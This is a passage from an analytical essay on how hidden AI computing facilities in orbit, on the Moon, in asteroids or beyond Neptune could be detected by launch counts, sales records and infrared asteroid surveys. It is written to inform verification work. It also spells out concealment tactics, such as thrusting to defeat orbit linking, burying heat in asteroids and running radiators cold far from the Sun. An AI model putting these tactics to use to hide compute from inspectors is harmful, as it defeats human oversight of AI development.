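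Even a perfect measurement of a satellite's mass would not show what was inside. The formula for mass accounting also assumes that a hidden computer needs its own arrays and radiators, but processors in a communications satellite can share the satellite's existing ones. Forethought estimates that a Starlink V3's solar arrays produce about 50 kilowatts. If an operator diverted 10 of those kilowatts to hidden processors, the processors would add 100 kilograms to a satellite of about 2 tonnes, at the ground rack's ratio of about 10 kilograms per kilowatt. Forethought says that SpaceX launched about 2,500 Starlinks in 2025. Launching the same number of modified V3 satellites each year would add 25 MW of hidden computing a year without any unexplained launches.

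Inspecting payloads before launch would address this weakness. SpaceX launched 85 percent of all spacecraft in 2025, according to BryceTech, so inspectors at a few factories and launch sites could examine most new spacecraft. But SpaceX also develops AI models, and its share of launches gives it the best opportunity to hide a computer. Inspectors would need its consent or a legal right of access.

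Sales records provide a separate check. At Forethought's price, the servers for a hidden 1 GW facility would cost about $25.6 billion, and the operator would have to explain where those servers had gone. This check applies equally to processors in dedicated data centers and in communications satellites, but a company that made its own chips could evade it more easily.

### Building the computers on the Moon

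The count would miss almost all hardware made in space. Musk has proposed building AI satellites in factories on the Moon and launching them with a mass driver, an electromagnetic track that accelerates cargo without a rocket. The Space Review's *Musk's Moon mania* reports that he told employees of his AI company, xAI, that launches from Earth could add 100 to 200 GW of computing a year and eventually a terawatt (1,000 GW), but that going further would require the Moon. He said lunar manufacturing could add 500 to 1,000 terawatts a year.

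Escaping the Moon requires a speed of about 2.4 km per second, which takes 2.8 megajoules per kilogram. Launching a 10,000-tonne facility would take about 8 gigawatt-hours, which its own 1 GW solar arrays could generate in eight hours. A launch track with an acceleration of 100 times Earth's gravity would be about 2.9 km long. The launch would produce no exhaust for an early-warning satellite to detect, but an infrared telescope could still detect the launched satellites once they were working.

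By Musk's numbers, 500 terawatts of satellites at 100 kilowatts per tonne would weigh 5 billion tonnes, more than twice the world's annual steel production. Launching that mass from the Moon in a year would take about 450 GW of continuous power, nearly as much as the United States uses in electricity.

About half a century ago, the physicist Gerard O'Neill and other advocates of space colonies proposed using a lunar mass driver to supply material for settlements in space. The Space Review notes that Musk has given no schedule for the factory and suggests that it may be decades away. Robert Zubrin, an advocate of settling Mars, called Musk's plan for a lunar city "nonsense," partly because the Moon lacks the resources to make a city self-sustaining. He also doubts that data centers on the Moon or in orbit can compete with those on the ground.

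Patrick Suermann, a professor of construction science at Texas A&M University, told Scientific American that a lunar factory would probably make economic sense because launching from the Moon takes less fuel, which he called the most expensive part of a launch. But Forethought puts propellant at about $900,000 per Starship flight, only about 6 percent of the total cost even when each stage flies ten times. Saving fuel would not pay for a factory on the Moon, though one might still be worthwhile if launches from Earth reached some other limit.

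A lunar factory could defeat mass accounting even if its chips came from Earth. Lunar soil contains silicon and aluminum for solar cells and structures. The main silicon die of an H100 weighs about 1.5 grams. A gigawatt could power about 1.4 million H100s, whose dies would weigh about 2 tonnes in total. If memory and packaging brought each processor to 100 grams, a single Starship could carry them all. One unexplained launch would then be enough for 1 GW, compared with 67 for a complete facility.

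The factory's machinery would still have to be launched from Earth, and observers could count the launches. That count would be a poor guide to the factory's later output if its machines could make more machines. Equipment that doubled its mass every year would grow from 100 to 10,000 tonnes in less than seven years. Nobody has built anything close to such a system.

Hardware would be even easier to ship from an asteroid. A rocky asteroid 1 km across has an escape speed of about half a meter per second, slower than a walk, so a factory there would not need a mass driver to launch its products. The asteroid would weigh about a billion tonnes, and 1 percent of that would be enough material for some 240 GW of computing, even at Forethought's 41,000 tonnes per gigawatt. Launch records would show only the equipment that left the Earth, perhaps decades earlier, so inspectors would have to look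 for the factory's heat.

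## What infrared asteroid surveys could find

Astronomers already search the space between the planets for faint, warm objects to learn which asteroids might hit the Earth. An asteroid absorbs sunlight and re-emits nearly all of it as infrared light. A telescope too far away to show an object's shape would see a computing facility much as it sees an asteroid, as a dim point moving slowly past the stars. The size of the smallest asteroid a survey can find is therefore a good guide to the power of the smallest facility it could find.

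### The asteroid that gives off as much heat

An asteroid of diameter D meters, at a distance of r AU from the Sun, absorbs and re-emits

P = a × (1,361 / r²) × πD²/4

watts, where a is the share of sunlight it absorbs. The darkest asteroids absorb about 98 percent, so a dark asteroid 1 km across at the Earth's distance from the Sun gives off 1.05 GW. Solving for the diameter gives 0.98 km × r × √P, with P in gigawatts. A facility emitting 1 GW matches an asteroid just under 1 km across near the Earth. In the main asteroid belt, between Mars and Jupiter, sunlight is weaker, and the matching asteroid at 2.5 AU is 2.4 km across.

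The formula counts all the heat a facility gives off. A solar-powered facility with 1 GW of processors emits about 3.6 GW, about as much as an asteroid 1.9 km across. A single AI1 satellite in orbit around the Sun would resemble a rock 25 to 30 meters across.

In 2005 the US Congress told NASA to find 90 percent of the near-Earth objects larger than 140 meters, which are big enough to devastate a region if they hit. Near-Earth objects are asteroids and comets that come within 1.3 AU of the Sun. At the Earth's distance from the Sun, a dark asteroid 140 meters across emits about 20 megawatts of heat, and one 1 km across emits about a gigawatt. Mainzer, Masiero and colleagues (2023), in *The Near-Earth Object Surveyor Mission*, estimate that astronomers have found about 40 percent of some 25,000 near-Earth asteroids larger than 140 meters, and more than 90 percent of the roughly 1,000 that are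 at least 1 km across. About 15,000 natural objects that would emit at least 20 megawatts at that distance are therefore still uncataloged, but fewer than 100 of them would emit a gigawatt or more.

### From dots to an orbit

A survey photographs the same patch of sky several times over a few hours. Software subtracts a reference image to remove the stars, then searches the remaining dots for sets that could be one object moving steadily. Such a set, called a tracklet, is too short to determine an orbit, so the survey has to photograph the object again days later. The Minor Planet Center, the international clearing house for asteroid observations, links tracklets from different nights and calculates an orbit.

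Brightness in visible light does not give an asteroid's size, because a small pale rock can reflect as much sunlight as a large dark one. Astronomers relate the two with

D = (1,329 / √p) × 10^(−H/5)

Here D is in kilometers and p is the albedo, a measure of how much light the surface reflects. H is the absolute magnitude, the brightness the object would have if it were fully lit and 1 AU from both the Sun and the observer. An object with an H of 19 is 940 meters across if its albedo is 0.05, but 420 meters across if its albedo is 0.25.

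Infrared brightness removes most of this ambiguity, as it does for debris near GEO. The orbit helps by giving the asteroid's distance from the Sun, which largely determines its temperature. The standard thermal model treats the asteroid as a sphere whose hottest point, directly under the Sun, has the temperature

T = [1,361a / (ηεσr²)]^(1/4)

The factor η, called the beaming parameter, accounts for roughness, spin and the heat the ground stores. The albedo is then calculated from the modeled diameter and the visible brightness. In *NEOWISE Reactivation Mission Year Two*, Nugent, Mainzer and colleagues (2016) compared results from NASA's WISE telescope with sizes measured by radar, spacecraft and other methods. They found typical errors of about 20 percent in diameter and 40 percent in albedo.

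The model assumes that all the heat comes from the Sun. Applying it to a reactor-powered facility would therefore overestimate the facility's size. The estimated albedo would then be unusually low, because the facility would reflect less light than expected for an object of that size. An albedo well below 0.02 would be suspicious, but the errors are too large for moderate amounts of extra heat to stand out.

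### The telescopes

In its primary mission in 2010, WISE detected more than 150,000 asteroids and comets, including over 30,000 that were previously unknown, according to *NEOWISE Reactivation Mission Year Three* (2017). After its coolant ran out, only its bands at 3.4 and 4.6 microns still worked. NASA restarted the telescope as NEOWISE in late 2013 to study asteroids and ended the survey in 2024.

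The replacement, NEO Surveyor, is the first space telescope designed specifically to find hazardous asteroids. It has a 50-centimeter mirror and will observe in two bands, 4 to 5.2 microns and 6 to 10 microns, from about 1.5 million km sunward of the Earth. NASA requires it to detect sources as faint as 65 to 120 microjanskys in the shorter band and 110 to 280 in the longer one, with a signal five times the noise. The exact limit depends on how brightly the dust between the planets glows in the direction observed.

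Global Science's *Un nuovo ‘investigatore’ di asteroidi* gives September 2027 as the earliest launch date for NEO Surveyor, the same month that Mainzer and colleagues gave in 2023. NASA's *NEO Surveyor’s Sunshade Gets Inspected* reports that the telescope's sunshade reached BAE Systems in Colorado in May 2026, ahead of schedule.

The Rubin Observatory uses an 8.4-meter mirror to detect asteroids by the sunlight they reflect. Its ten-year survey began on June 29, 2026. Kurlander, Bernardinelli and colleagues (2025), in *Predictions of the LSST Solar System Yield*, expect single images to reach about magnitude 24.0 over 27,000 square degrees, two-thirds of the sky. The main asteroid surveys of recent years, Pan-STARRS and Catalina, reach magnitude 21.5 to 22.

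The catalogs held about 1.4 million objects in December 2024. Kurlander and colleagues simulated the whole Rubin survey and predict that it will raise the totals to 127,000 near-Earth objects and 5.09 million main-belt asteroids. About 70 percent of the belt discoveries should come in the first two years. Early data support the prediction that Rubin will find objects quickly. Discover Magazine's *The Vera C. Rubin Observatory Recently Spotted Around 11,000 Asteroids* reports that in a month and a half of test observations, Rubin found more than 11,000 new asteroids, including 33 near-Earth objects, and recorded 80,000 known ones.

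Forecasts of survey completeness cover slightly different populations. The Planetary Society's *The Vera C. Rubin Observatory, making a 10-year time-lapse* says that Rubin should raise the known share of near-Earth objects above 140 meters from 40 to 70 percent. *The NEO Surveyor Near Earth Asteroid Known Object Model* (2023) predicts that more than 80 percent of potentially hazardous asteroids above that size, whose orbits pass within 0.05 AU of the Earth's, will be known after NEO Surveyor's first five years. Mainzer and colleagues expect 90 percent within ten years of launch, not counting Rubin's discoveries.

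They also predict that NEO Surveyor will find more than 99 percent of inner-belt asteroids and 91 percent of middle-belt asteroids down to 750 meters, and probably over 90 percent of outer-belt asteroids larger than 1 km. By the heat formula, asteroids at those limits emit roughly 80 to 110 megawatts. NEO Surveyor should therefore be able to detect nearly any facility in the belt that emits a few hundred megawatts from radiators at ordinary computer temperatures.

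### Heat sources of 10 MW, 1 GW and 100 GW

The table compares three facilities in two places. The near-Earth one is 1 AU from the Sun and 0.3 AU from the telescope, and the main-belt one is 2.5 AU from the Sun and 2 AU from the telescope. The infrared values follow from the inverse-square law if radiators at 300 K emit all the heat evenly. The WISE limit is approximate and applies to a single exposure, because a moving object changes position between exposures and they can't simply be added together. The Rubin values hold if the facility reflects as much sunlight as the matching asteroid, at an albedo of 0.05.

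| Heat and place | Matching dark asteroid | WISE at 12 microns (limit about 3 mJy) | NEO Surveyor at 6–10 microns (limit 0.11–0.28 mJy) | Rubin (limit magnitude 24.0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 MW near Earth | 98 m | 1.2 mJy | 0.46 mJy | 24.2 |
| 1 GW near Earth | 0.98 km | 120 mJy | 46 mJy | 19.2 |
| 100 GW near Earth | 9.8 km | 12,000 mJy | 4,600 mJy | 14.2 |
| 10 MW in the main belt | 240 m | 0.03 mJy | 0.01 mJy | 26.5 |
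| 1 GW in the main belt | 2.4 km | 2.6 mJy | 1.0 mJy | 21.5 |
| 100 GW in the main belt | 24 km | 260 mJy | 100 mJy | 16.5 |

NEO Surveyor could detect the 10-megawatt facility near the Earth, which WISE would have missed and Rubin would just miss. None of the three could detect a 10-megawatt facility in the main belt. A 1-gigawatt facility there would be several times brighter than NEO Surveyor's limit, but slightly too faint for a single WISE exposure. NEOWISE was much less sensitive to radiators at these temperatures, because a 300 K surface emits little at 4.6 microns. A 1-gigawatt facility is detectable in that band only within about 1 AU.

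Rubin's column is less certain than the others because an operator can control reflected light more easily than heat. A solar-powered facility needs a large array and would usually be brighter than the table suggests. A facility with a reactor needs only radiators, about 1.2 square kilometers of panel for 1 GW at 300 K. Rubin would miss those panels in the main belt only if they reflected no more light toward the Earth than a surface of the same area with an albedo of 2 percent. Turning them edge-on to the Sun might achieve that, but it would not hide them from NEO Surveyor.

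A new facility might also attract attention because it is new. In the survey model of Mainzer and colleagues, the catalog of main-belt asteroids is essentially complete down to an H of 17.75 in the inner belt, 17.25 in the middle and 16.75 in the outer belt. The asteroid that matches 1 GW at 2.5 AU has an H of about 16.9, so a facility that reflected as much light would appear in a region where astronomers had already found nearly everything that bright. A facility that was there before the surveys began would already be in the catalog, among the roughly 250,000 main-belt asteroids in the model that are at least 2.4 km across.

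Temperature would help to separate a 1 GW facility from those asteroids. At 2.5 AU the hottest point on a dark asteroid is near 250 K, 50 K cooler than the facility's radiators. The ratio of brightness at 4.6 microns to brightness at 8 microns is about 2.5 times as high for a 300 K surface as for a 250 K one. The facility's signal in NEO Surveyor's shorter band would be about 76 microjanskys, roughly at the detection limit. Operators can take up to 20 times as many exposures of an object of special interest, which would reduce the noise by a factor of about 4.5 and make the comparison possible.

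### Gaps in coverage and linking

A telescope sensitive enough to detect a facility will still miss it if the facility stays outside the area the telescope searches. NEO Surveyor will search between 45 and 120 degrees from the Sun and within 40 degrees of the plane of the Earth's orbit. Main-belt objects regularly pass through this region as the Earth overtakes them. A facility orbiting the Sun at less than about 0.7 AU would never enter it, because it would always appear less than 45 degrees from the Sun.

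A larger gap lies along the Earth's own orbit. A facility that orbits the Sun at the same distance and speed as the Earth, but more than 90 degrees ahead or behind, stays within 45 degrees of the Sun in the sky. This hides half of the Earth's orbit, and only a telescope stationed elsewhere in the solar system could search that half.

NEO Surveyor will not cover the Earth's surroundings either. The telescope sits between the Earth and the Sun, so the Earth is behind it as it looks toward the Sun. Its search region excludes everything within about 1.3 million km of the Earth, more than three times the Moon's distance, including the poorly watched space between GEO and the Moon.

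Even when a facility is bright enough and in view, software has to link its sightings. NEO Surveyor combines six 30-second exposures into one observation, and observes each field four times over six to nine hours to form a tracklet. It returns about two weeks later to form a second tracklet. Mainzer and colleagues assume that the software detects 85 percent of sources with a signal 5 to 10 times the noise, and 99 percent of those above 20 times the noise. At 85 percent, a faint source would be detected in all four observations only about half the time. Based on experience with NEOWISE, they also assume that linking succeeds 99 percent of the time at each stage. For Rubin, *The Scientific Impact of the Vera C. Rubin Observatory's Legacy Survey* (2020) reports simulated linking rates above 99 percent overall and at least 93 percent for near-Earth objects.

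Detection also depends on how fast an object moves across the sky. NEO Surveyor's main search accepts motions between 0.008 and 8 degrees a day, and separate searches for slower and faster objects follow. At right angles to the Sun, an object beyond about 25 AU moves too slowly for the main search. An object passing at 10 km per second moves too fast for it unless it is at least 6 million km away. The telescope could detect the radiators of a single AI1 satellite out to only 8 to 12 million km, so the main search could find one passing at that speed only in a fairly narrow range of distances.

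A facility could also run its engines to prevent surveys from linking its detections. An acceleration of 0.0001 meters per second squared for 13 days would move it 63,000 km from its predicted path, or 87 arcseconds seen from 1 AU away. For a 14,000-tonne facility, electric thrusters with an exhaust speed of 30 km per second would use about 4 tonnes of propellant a day. The facility's heat would remain just as visible, and the Minor Planet Center would accumulate bright tracklets that fitted no natural orbit. Somebody would have to notice this pattern among the many other unmatched tracklets in the center's files.

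Outsiders will be able to look for such patterns because NASA plans to release NEO Surveyor's images and source lists every six months. Under a new procedure for Rubin's data, the observatory has to vet discoveries outsiders make before the Minor Planet Center will consider them for the official catalog, according to Rubin Observatory's *Guidance for submitting Rubin (X05) Solar System discoveries to the MPC* (2026).

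### Spacecraft mistaken for asteroids

Asteroid surveys have already found artificial objects by accident. In September 2002 the amateur astronomer Bill Yeung discovered J002E3, an object in a distant orbit around the Earth. Astronomers traced its path backward and found that it had been orbiting the Sun until only months before. Its colors matched white titanium-dioxide paint, and they concluded that it was probably the third stage of the rocket that launched Apollo 12 in 1969.

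The Pan-STARRS survey found 2020 SO in September 2020, on an orbit around the Sun suspiciously like the Earth's. Its path led back to the Earth in September 1966, when NASA launched the Moon lander Surveyor 2 on an Atlas rocket with a Centaur upper stage. Over the next months, sunlight pushed the object off the path it would have followed under gravity alone, so it had to be light for its size. Astronomers then found that its spectrum matched that of another Centaur still in space.

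The drift caused by sunlight is a sensitive way to tell an artificial object from a rock. A Centaur stage has a cross-section of about 0.01 square meters per kilogram, some 80 times that of a solid rock 6 meters across. In three months, sunlight would move the stage more than 1,000 km and the rock less than 20 km. A 1 GW solar-powered facility built at AI1's ratio of power to mass would have about 0.2 square meters per kilogram. It would drift some 3,000 km in a month, or about 4 arcseconds as seen from 1 AU. NASA requires NEO Surveyor to measure the positions of bright sources to within half an arcsecond. Analysts might at first mistake part of the drift for a slightly different orbit, so a firm result could take several months.

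No natural object of that apparent size would drift so far, because a 1 km asteroid has less than a hundred-thousandth of the facility's area per kilogram. The test would show that the object was artificial, or at least extremely light, but not that it was a computer. The test would also work poorly on a reactor-powered facility that kept its radiators edge-on to the Sun.

On January 2, 2025, the Minor Planet Center listed a third object, 2018 CN41, as a new near-Earth asteroid. It deleted the entry the next day because the object was the Tesla Roadster that SpaceX had launched into orbit around the Sun in February 2018. Astronomers could identify it quickly because they could match it to the car's published trajectory. An undeclared facility would have no published trajectory, and if it had used its engines since leaving Earth, analysts could not trace it back to a launch either.

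### A computer inside an asteroid

An operator could avoid the sunlight test by putting the computer inside a natural asteroid, which is already in the catalog, has the mass of a rock and is expected to be warm. Suppose the computer produces 100 megawatts of heat, spread evenly over the surface of a dark asteroid 1 km across at the Earth's distance from the Sun. The surface area is 3.14 square kilometers, so the computer adds 32 watts per square meter to the average of 333 supplied by sunlight. If the whole surface were equally warm, its temperature would rise from 284 to 291 K.

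An increase of about 7 K is within the error of the usual thermal models, and a telescope would record an even smaller change. Most of the infrared comes from the sunlit side, where 32 watts add little to the midday sunlight. The hottest point would warm from about 402 to 404 K and become about 3 percent brighter at 8 microns. An observer would overestimate the asteroid's diameter by 1 or 2 percent, well within the typical error of about 20 percent. NEO Surveyor should measure brightness to within 4 to 7 percent, but the observer would still need to know how bright the asteroid would be without the computer.

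The night side is a better place to look. The added 32 watts would keep it from cooling below 158 K, but a natural asteroid's night side can be that warm from heat stored during the day. At 1 GW, however, the night side would never fall below about 281 K, and observers viewing the asteroid from behind could hardly miss this warmth.

The power an operator can hide this way grows with the asteroid's surface area, so a body 10 km across could hide 10 GW with the same 7 K rise. An operator can hide less power farther from the Sun. In the main belt at 2.5 AU, 100 MW would warm the 1 km asteroid by about 22 K on the same assumption.

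Rock conducts heat far too poorly to spread it this way unaided. In the most favorable arrangement, small computers fill the asteroid evenly. The heat crossing a sphere of radius r inside a body of radius R is then P(r/R)³, and conduction requires

P(r/R)³ = −4πr²k (dT/dr)

where k is the conductivity of the rock. Integrating from the center to the surface gives a temperature difference of

ΔT = P / (8πkR)

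Solid rock has a thermal conductivity k of about 2 watts per meter per kelvin, so 100 megawatts in a 1 km body would make the center about 4,000 K hotter than the surface. The rock would melt well before reaching that temperature. The processors would need the center to stay within 60 K of the surface, which limits the power to about 1.5 megawatts. A single chamber 100 meters across at the center could shed only about 84 kilowatts, half the average power of one AI1 satellite. Many asteroids of this size are loose piles of rubble, which conduct heat even less well.

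The operator would therefore have to pump coolant outward through pipes beneath the whole surface of the asteroid. To deliver 32 watts per square meter through solid rock with a temperature drop of 50 K, the pipes would have to be about 3 meters deep. Under fine dust, which insulates hundreds of times better, they could be no more than a centimeter or two deep.

Ordinary radiators on the surface would be much simpler to build. At 300 K they would cover about 0.24 square kilometers, or 8 percent of the asteroid's surface. But they would form a hot patch that rotated in and out of view. On the night side, the patch would outshine all the ground around it at 8 microns. An observer could recognize that pattern without knowing the asteroid's exact size.

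The operator could store the heat in the rock for a limited time. Warming a billion tonnes of rock by 60 K takes about 15 years at 100 megawatts, and for most of that time the surface would show almost no extra heat. Heat spreads only about 20 meters through solid rock in 15 years, so the coolant would have to run through boreholes some 40 meters apart, totaling around 330 km in length. Once the rock had warmed up, the operator would have to release the heat or move to another asteroid.

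The source of electricity matters as much as the plumbing. With a 20 percent efficient reactor, 100 megawatts of computing would release 500 megawatts of heat in total, raising the asteroid's mean temperature by about 29 K instead of 7 K. Solar cells on the asteroid would add no net heat, but if they lay flat, they would have to cover more than a third of the surface. Rubin might detect the change in the asteroid's color and brightness if the operator installed them after its survey began.

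## Cold computing far from the Sun

An operator could also try to hide a computer by running it cold, far from the Sun. A 1 GW facility beyond Neptune, 50 AU away, with radiators at 50 K would be at least 10,000 times too faint for IRAS, the satellite that made the first infrared survey of the sky in 1983, to detect. But its radiators would have to be more than a thousand times as large as warm ones, and today's chips would gain little from the cold.

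### Temperature, efficiency and area

The Landauer limit falls in proportion to temperature, so a computer working at the limit could erase six times as many bits per joule at 50 K as at 300 K. The temperature that matters is the radiator's. Suppose that a refrigerator holds the chip at a temperature T_c while the radiator is at a higher temperature T_h. Erasing a bit releases kT_c ln 2 of heat in the chip. An ideal refrigerator that removes an amount of heat Q from the chip delivers Q × T_h/T_c to the radiator, so for each bit the radiator must shed

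kT_c ln 2 × (T_h/T_c) = kT_h ln 2

A chip running at the radiator's temperature would produce the same amount of heat. The operator therefore must also cool the radiator to benefit from the cold.

By the fourth-power law, a perfect emitter at 50 K radiates only 0.35 watts per square meter, so radiating 1 GW requires about 2,800 square kilometers of surface. A square panel that radiates from both faces would need half that area, or about 38 km on a side.

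For a fixed amount of computing at the Landauer limit, the area grows more slowly, because the computer also produces less heat as it gets colder. If it erases N bits per second, its power is P = NkT ln 2, and the emitting area is

A = P/(σT⁴) = Nk ln 2/(σT³)

The table gives both cases for a perfect emitter. The last two columns apply only to a computer at the Landauer limit.

| Radiator temperature | Peak wavelength | Emitting surface for 1 GW | Heat from the work that takes 1 GW at 300 K | Emitting surface for that work |
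|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 K | 9.7 microns | 2.2 km² | 1 GW | 2.2 km² |
| 100 K | 29 microns | 180 km² | 330 MW | 59 km² |
| 50 K | 58 microns | 2,800 km² | 170 MW | 470 km² |
| 20 K | 145 microns | 110,000 km² | 67 MW | 7,300 km² |

Even a foil of 10 grams per square meter would weigh about 14,000 tonnes at the size needed for 1 GW at 50 K. That is as much as a whole facility built at AI1's ratio of power to mass, and the figure excludes the pipes that would carry heat across 38 km. Inspectors counting launches would have more mass to notice, unless the operator made the foil from local material.

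### Why present chips gain little

A simple logic step in a current chip uses at least 10,000 kT, while the Landauer limit is about 0.7 kT. Cooling the chip from 300 to 50 K reduces only the Landauer part of that energy, which saves less than 0.01 percent of the total.

Most of the energy goes into charging and discharging capacitors. A capacitor stores ½CV², where C is its capacitance and V the voltage, and neither depends directly on temperature. Cooling helps indirectly, because cold transistors leak less current and switch more sharply, which lets engineers lower the voltage. Halving the voltage cuts the stored energy to a quarter. But a radiator at 50 K needs about 1,300 times the area for each watt, far more than a fourfold saving can offset. With present technology, an operator would choose such a cold radiator only for concealment.

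### A gigawatt at 50 AU

At a distance of 50 AU, a 1 GW source has a flux of 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁸ watts per square meter. A blackbody at 50 K emits about 1.4 × 10⁻¹³ of its power per hertz at 60 microns. Multiplying the two gives a flux density of about 0.02 millijanskys at that wavelength.

*A Search for Planet Nine with IRAS and AKARI Data* (Phan, Goto and colleagues, 2025) gives IRAS's detection limit at 60 microns as 0.6 janskys in its main catalog and 0.2 janskys in its faint-source catalog. The facility would be about 30,000 times too faint for the main catalog and 10,000 times too faint for the faint-source catalog. To reach the lower limit, it would have to emit 10 terawatts from a surface about the size of Africa.

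Cooling the radiator does not reduce the total heat from a given electrical load. At its peak, a 50 K radiator is about six times as bright per hertz as a 300 K radiator of the same power, because it emits over a narrower range of frequencies. The colder radiator is harder to find because the most sensitive wide surveys work at shorter wavelengths. At 50 AU, a 1 GW facility with 300 K radiators would be about 70 to 170 times too faint for NEO Surveyor. With 50 K radiators, it would emit practically nothing in that telescope's bands.

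The cold facility would also be hard to identify. A dark natural object 49 km across at that distance absorbs and re-emits 1 GW of sunlight, and its warmest point is about 56 K. The Kuiper belt, a band of icy bodies between about 30 and 55 AU, contains many objects of that size. An astronomer who measured the facility's heat and temperature would probably mistake it for one of them. A facility at 300 K would be easier to distinguish, because nothing natural there would be that warm.

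Sunlight at 50 AU delivers 0.54 watts per square meter, more than one face of the radiator emits. The operator would therefore keep the panels edge-on to the Sun or behind a shade. Seen from 50 AU, the Earth is never more than about 1.1 degrees from the Sun, so panels edge-on to the Sun are also nearly edge-on to the Earth. Observers on Earth would see at most 2 percent of each panel's face, and the signal would fall below 0.001 millijanskys. Nearly all of humanity's telescopes are in the same small patch of sky as seen from 50 AU, whereas an operator closer to the Sun would have to consider telescopes in many directions.

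### Where the power would come from

Solar power would undo much of this concealment. Generating 1 GW with cells that convert a quarter of the sunlight would take about 7,300 square kilometers of array. The array must face the Sun, so it would also face the Earth. It would give off another 3 GW of heat at about 44 K.

A reactor could be much smaller. At 20 percent efficiency, it would consume about 2 tonnes of uranium-235 a year and produce 4 GW of waste heat along with the 1 GW of electricity. If its radiators ran at 800 K, like those of the SP-100, the facility would be only 10 to 20 times too faint for NEO Surveyor to detect in its shorter band. To stay hidden, the operator would have to run the power plant's radiators cold too.

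Cold radiators would at least make the plant more efficient. A heat engine's efficiency can be at most 1 − T_c/T_h, where T_h is now the temperature of the heat source and T_c that of the radiator. With a source at 800 K and a radiator at 50 K, the limit is 94 percent. A plant that achieved half of that would reduce the facility's total heat from 5 GW to about 2.1 GW, which would still require about 6,000 square kilometers of emitting surface at 50 K.

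### Reflected sunlight and blocked starlight

Far from the Sun, reflected sunlight weakens with the fourth power of distance, while heat from an object's own power source weakens only with the square. *Cosmologists in Search of Planet Nine* (2016) notes that any object whose internal power exceeds the sunlight falling on it must give off more energy as heat than as reflected sunlight. A facility at 50 AU might still be easier to find in visible light, because visible-light cameras are much more sensitive than far-infrared ones.

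If the 1,400-square-kilometer radiator panel faced the Sun and reflected 90 percent of the light, its magnitude would be about 24.6. If it reflected 10 percent, its magnitude would be near 27. A single Rubin image reaches magnitude 24.0, so it would miss the panel in either case, and turning the panel edge-on would make it fainter still. A solar array for 1 GW that reflected 5 percent of sunlight would have a magnitude of about 26. Software could detect the array by adding about 40 images, but only after shifting them to follow its motion.

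Astronomers can overlook much larger objects at this distance. On October 13, 2026, Matthew Holman of the Center for Astrophysics found 2026 ED138, a possible dwarf planet about 46 AU away, in images that Rubin had taken between March and July. It also appears in another camera's images going back to 2016, according to Universe Today's *The Rubin Observatory Finds Its First Dwarf Planet Candidate*. *A Century-Long Archival Search and Analysis of the Rubin Observatory-Discovered Dwarf Planet* (Murtagh, Chandler and colleagues, 2026) describes a later search for it in older archives.

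The object is 600 to 1,500 km wide, according to IBTimes UK's *Astronomers Find Mysterious Object Beyond Neptune and Experience 'Excited Disbelief' Over Discovery*. At 1,000 km, its disk would have about 560 times the area of the 1 GW radiator panel. Clubic's *Notre Système solaire cache peut-être une sixième planète naine* reports that it lies near the plane of the Milky Way, where other telescopes recorded it as a faint dot among the stars. Astronomers didn't notice this object until 2026, so the catalogs are weak evidence against a facility with hundreds of times less area.

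Astronomers could also detect a facility when it passes in front of a star. A 38 km panel seen face-on would block the star for about 1.5 seconds. But its shadow on the Earth would be only about 38 km wide, so one telescope would record such an event every 20 to 30 years, even if it continuously watched all of the roughly one billion stars brighter than magnitude 20. A panel seen edge-on would appear as a strip less than 1 km wide. Starlight would bend around such a narrow obstacle at this distance, so the star would dim but not disappear.

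Blocked starlight is more useful for examining a known object. Observers spread across the shadow's path could time the star's disappearance to work out the object's outline. A thin strip or a square would be very hard to explain as a natural body.

### What searches for a ninth planet can reach

Astronomers have searched far beyond Neptune for the faint heat of a hypothetical planet. In 2016 Konstantin Batygin and Michael Brown of Caltech proposed that an unseen planet, with about ten times the Earth's mass and an average distance of 700 AU from the Sun, had pulled several Kuiper belt objects into similar orbits. Others suspect that the orbits seem to cluster only because of where telescopes happened to look.

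Most of such a planet's heat would come from its interior. In the models used by Naess, Aiola and colleagues (2021), in *The Atacama Cosmology Telescope*, a planet of five Earth masses is at about 42 K. Given its modeled radius, it would emit about 800 terawatts. Limits from searches for the planet can therefore be converted into limits on computers. The table gives the heat that a 50 K source at 500 AU would have to emit for each instrument to detect it.

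| Instrument | Wavelength | Detection limit | Heat needed at 500 AU |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRAS, faint sources | 60 microns | 0.2 Jy | 1,000 TW |
| AKARI, slow-moving sources | 90 microns | 0.21 Jy | 720 TW |
| Atacama Cosmology Telescope | 2 millimeters | 0.004–0.012 Jy | 990–3,000 TW |

At that distance, these instruments would detect a computing facility only if it gave off about as much heat as a planet. Astronomers could tell the two apart by their gravity. An 800-terawatt facility with foil radiators and AI1's ratio of power to mass would have less than a trillionth of the planet's mass and would not disturb the Kuiper belt.

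At 50 AU, the heat needed for detection falls to about 10 terawatts for IRAS and 7 for AKARI, a Japanese satellite that surveyed the sky in 2006 and 2007. Software designed to find a distant planet could still reject a facility at that distance because the facility would move too fast. Phan and colleagues looked for pairs of IRAS and AKARI sources that could be the same object seen 23 years apart, and accepted only pairs separated by 42 to 69.6 arcminutes. An object at 50 AU would have moved about 23 degrees in that time.

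They found 13 pairs, and only one remained after they inspected the images. Its two sources are 47.5 arcminutes apart, but two positions are too few to determine an orbit. Their distance estimate looks doubtful. They expect an object at 700 AU to move 42 arcminutes in 23 years, but *Searching for giant planets in the outer Solar System* (Sedgwick and Serjeant, 2022) gives about 27 arcminutes for a circular orbit. Even an object moving fast enough to escape the Sun would move only about 38 arcminutes at that distance. If the two sources are a single real object on a circular orbit, it is probably about 480 AU away, although the Earth's motion could account for part of the shift.

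According to the Ukrainian news outlet 24 Kanal, Brown called the work serious but said it did not estimate how likely noise was to produce such a pair. He also said the object's orbit did not match his prediction, though the object might be something real and unexpected. The News International's *First possible evidence of Planet Nine found in infrared data* describes the planet as still unconfirmed.

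False detections are the main difficulty near the limits of these surveys. In *A Far-Infrared Search for Planet Nine Using AKARI All-Sky Survey* (2025), Chen, Goto and colleagues began with 5.3 million detections from single scans, many probably caused by cosmic rays. They restricted the search to a promising region with 50,033 detections, removed known sources and false signals, and ended with two candidates. Sedgwick and Serjeant found 535 candidate pairs, all in or near wisps of galactic dust that probably produced the signals. An inspector looking for a cold computer would face the same problem and know even less about where to look.

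Naess and colleagues looked for fainter sources by adding together seven years of images along each possible path, the same method DARPA-funded software uses for objects beyond GEO. They found no significant source, and ruled out about 17 percent of the possibilities for a planet of five Earth masses and about 9 percent for one of ten Earth masses. The method also works in visible light. *Multi-year stacking searches for solar system bodies* (2025) estimates that combining six years of images from ZTF, a survey in California, could detect or rule out the planet in about 80 percent of the cases that earlier searches left open.

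### Migration to colder regions

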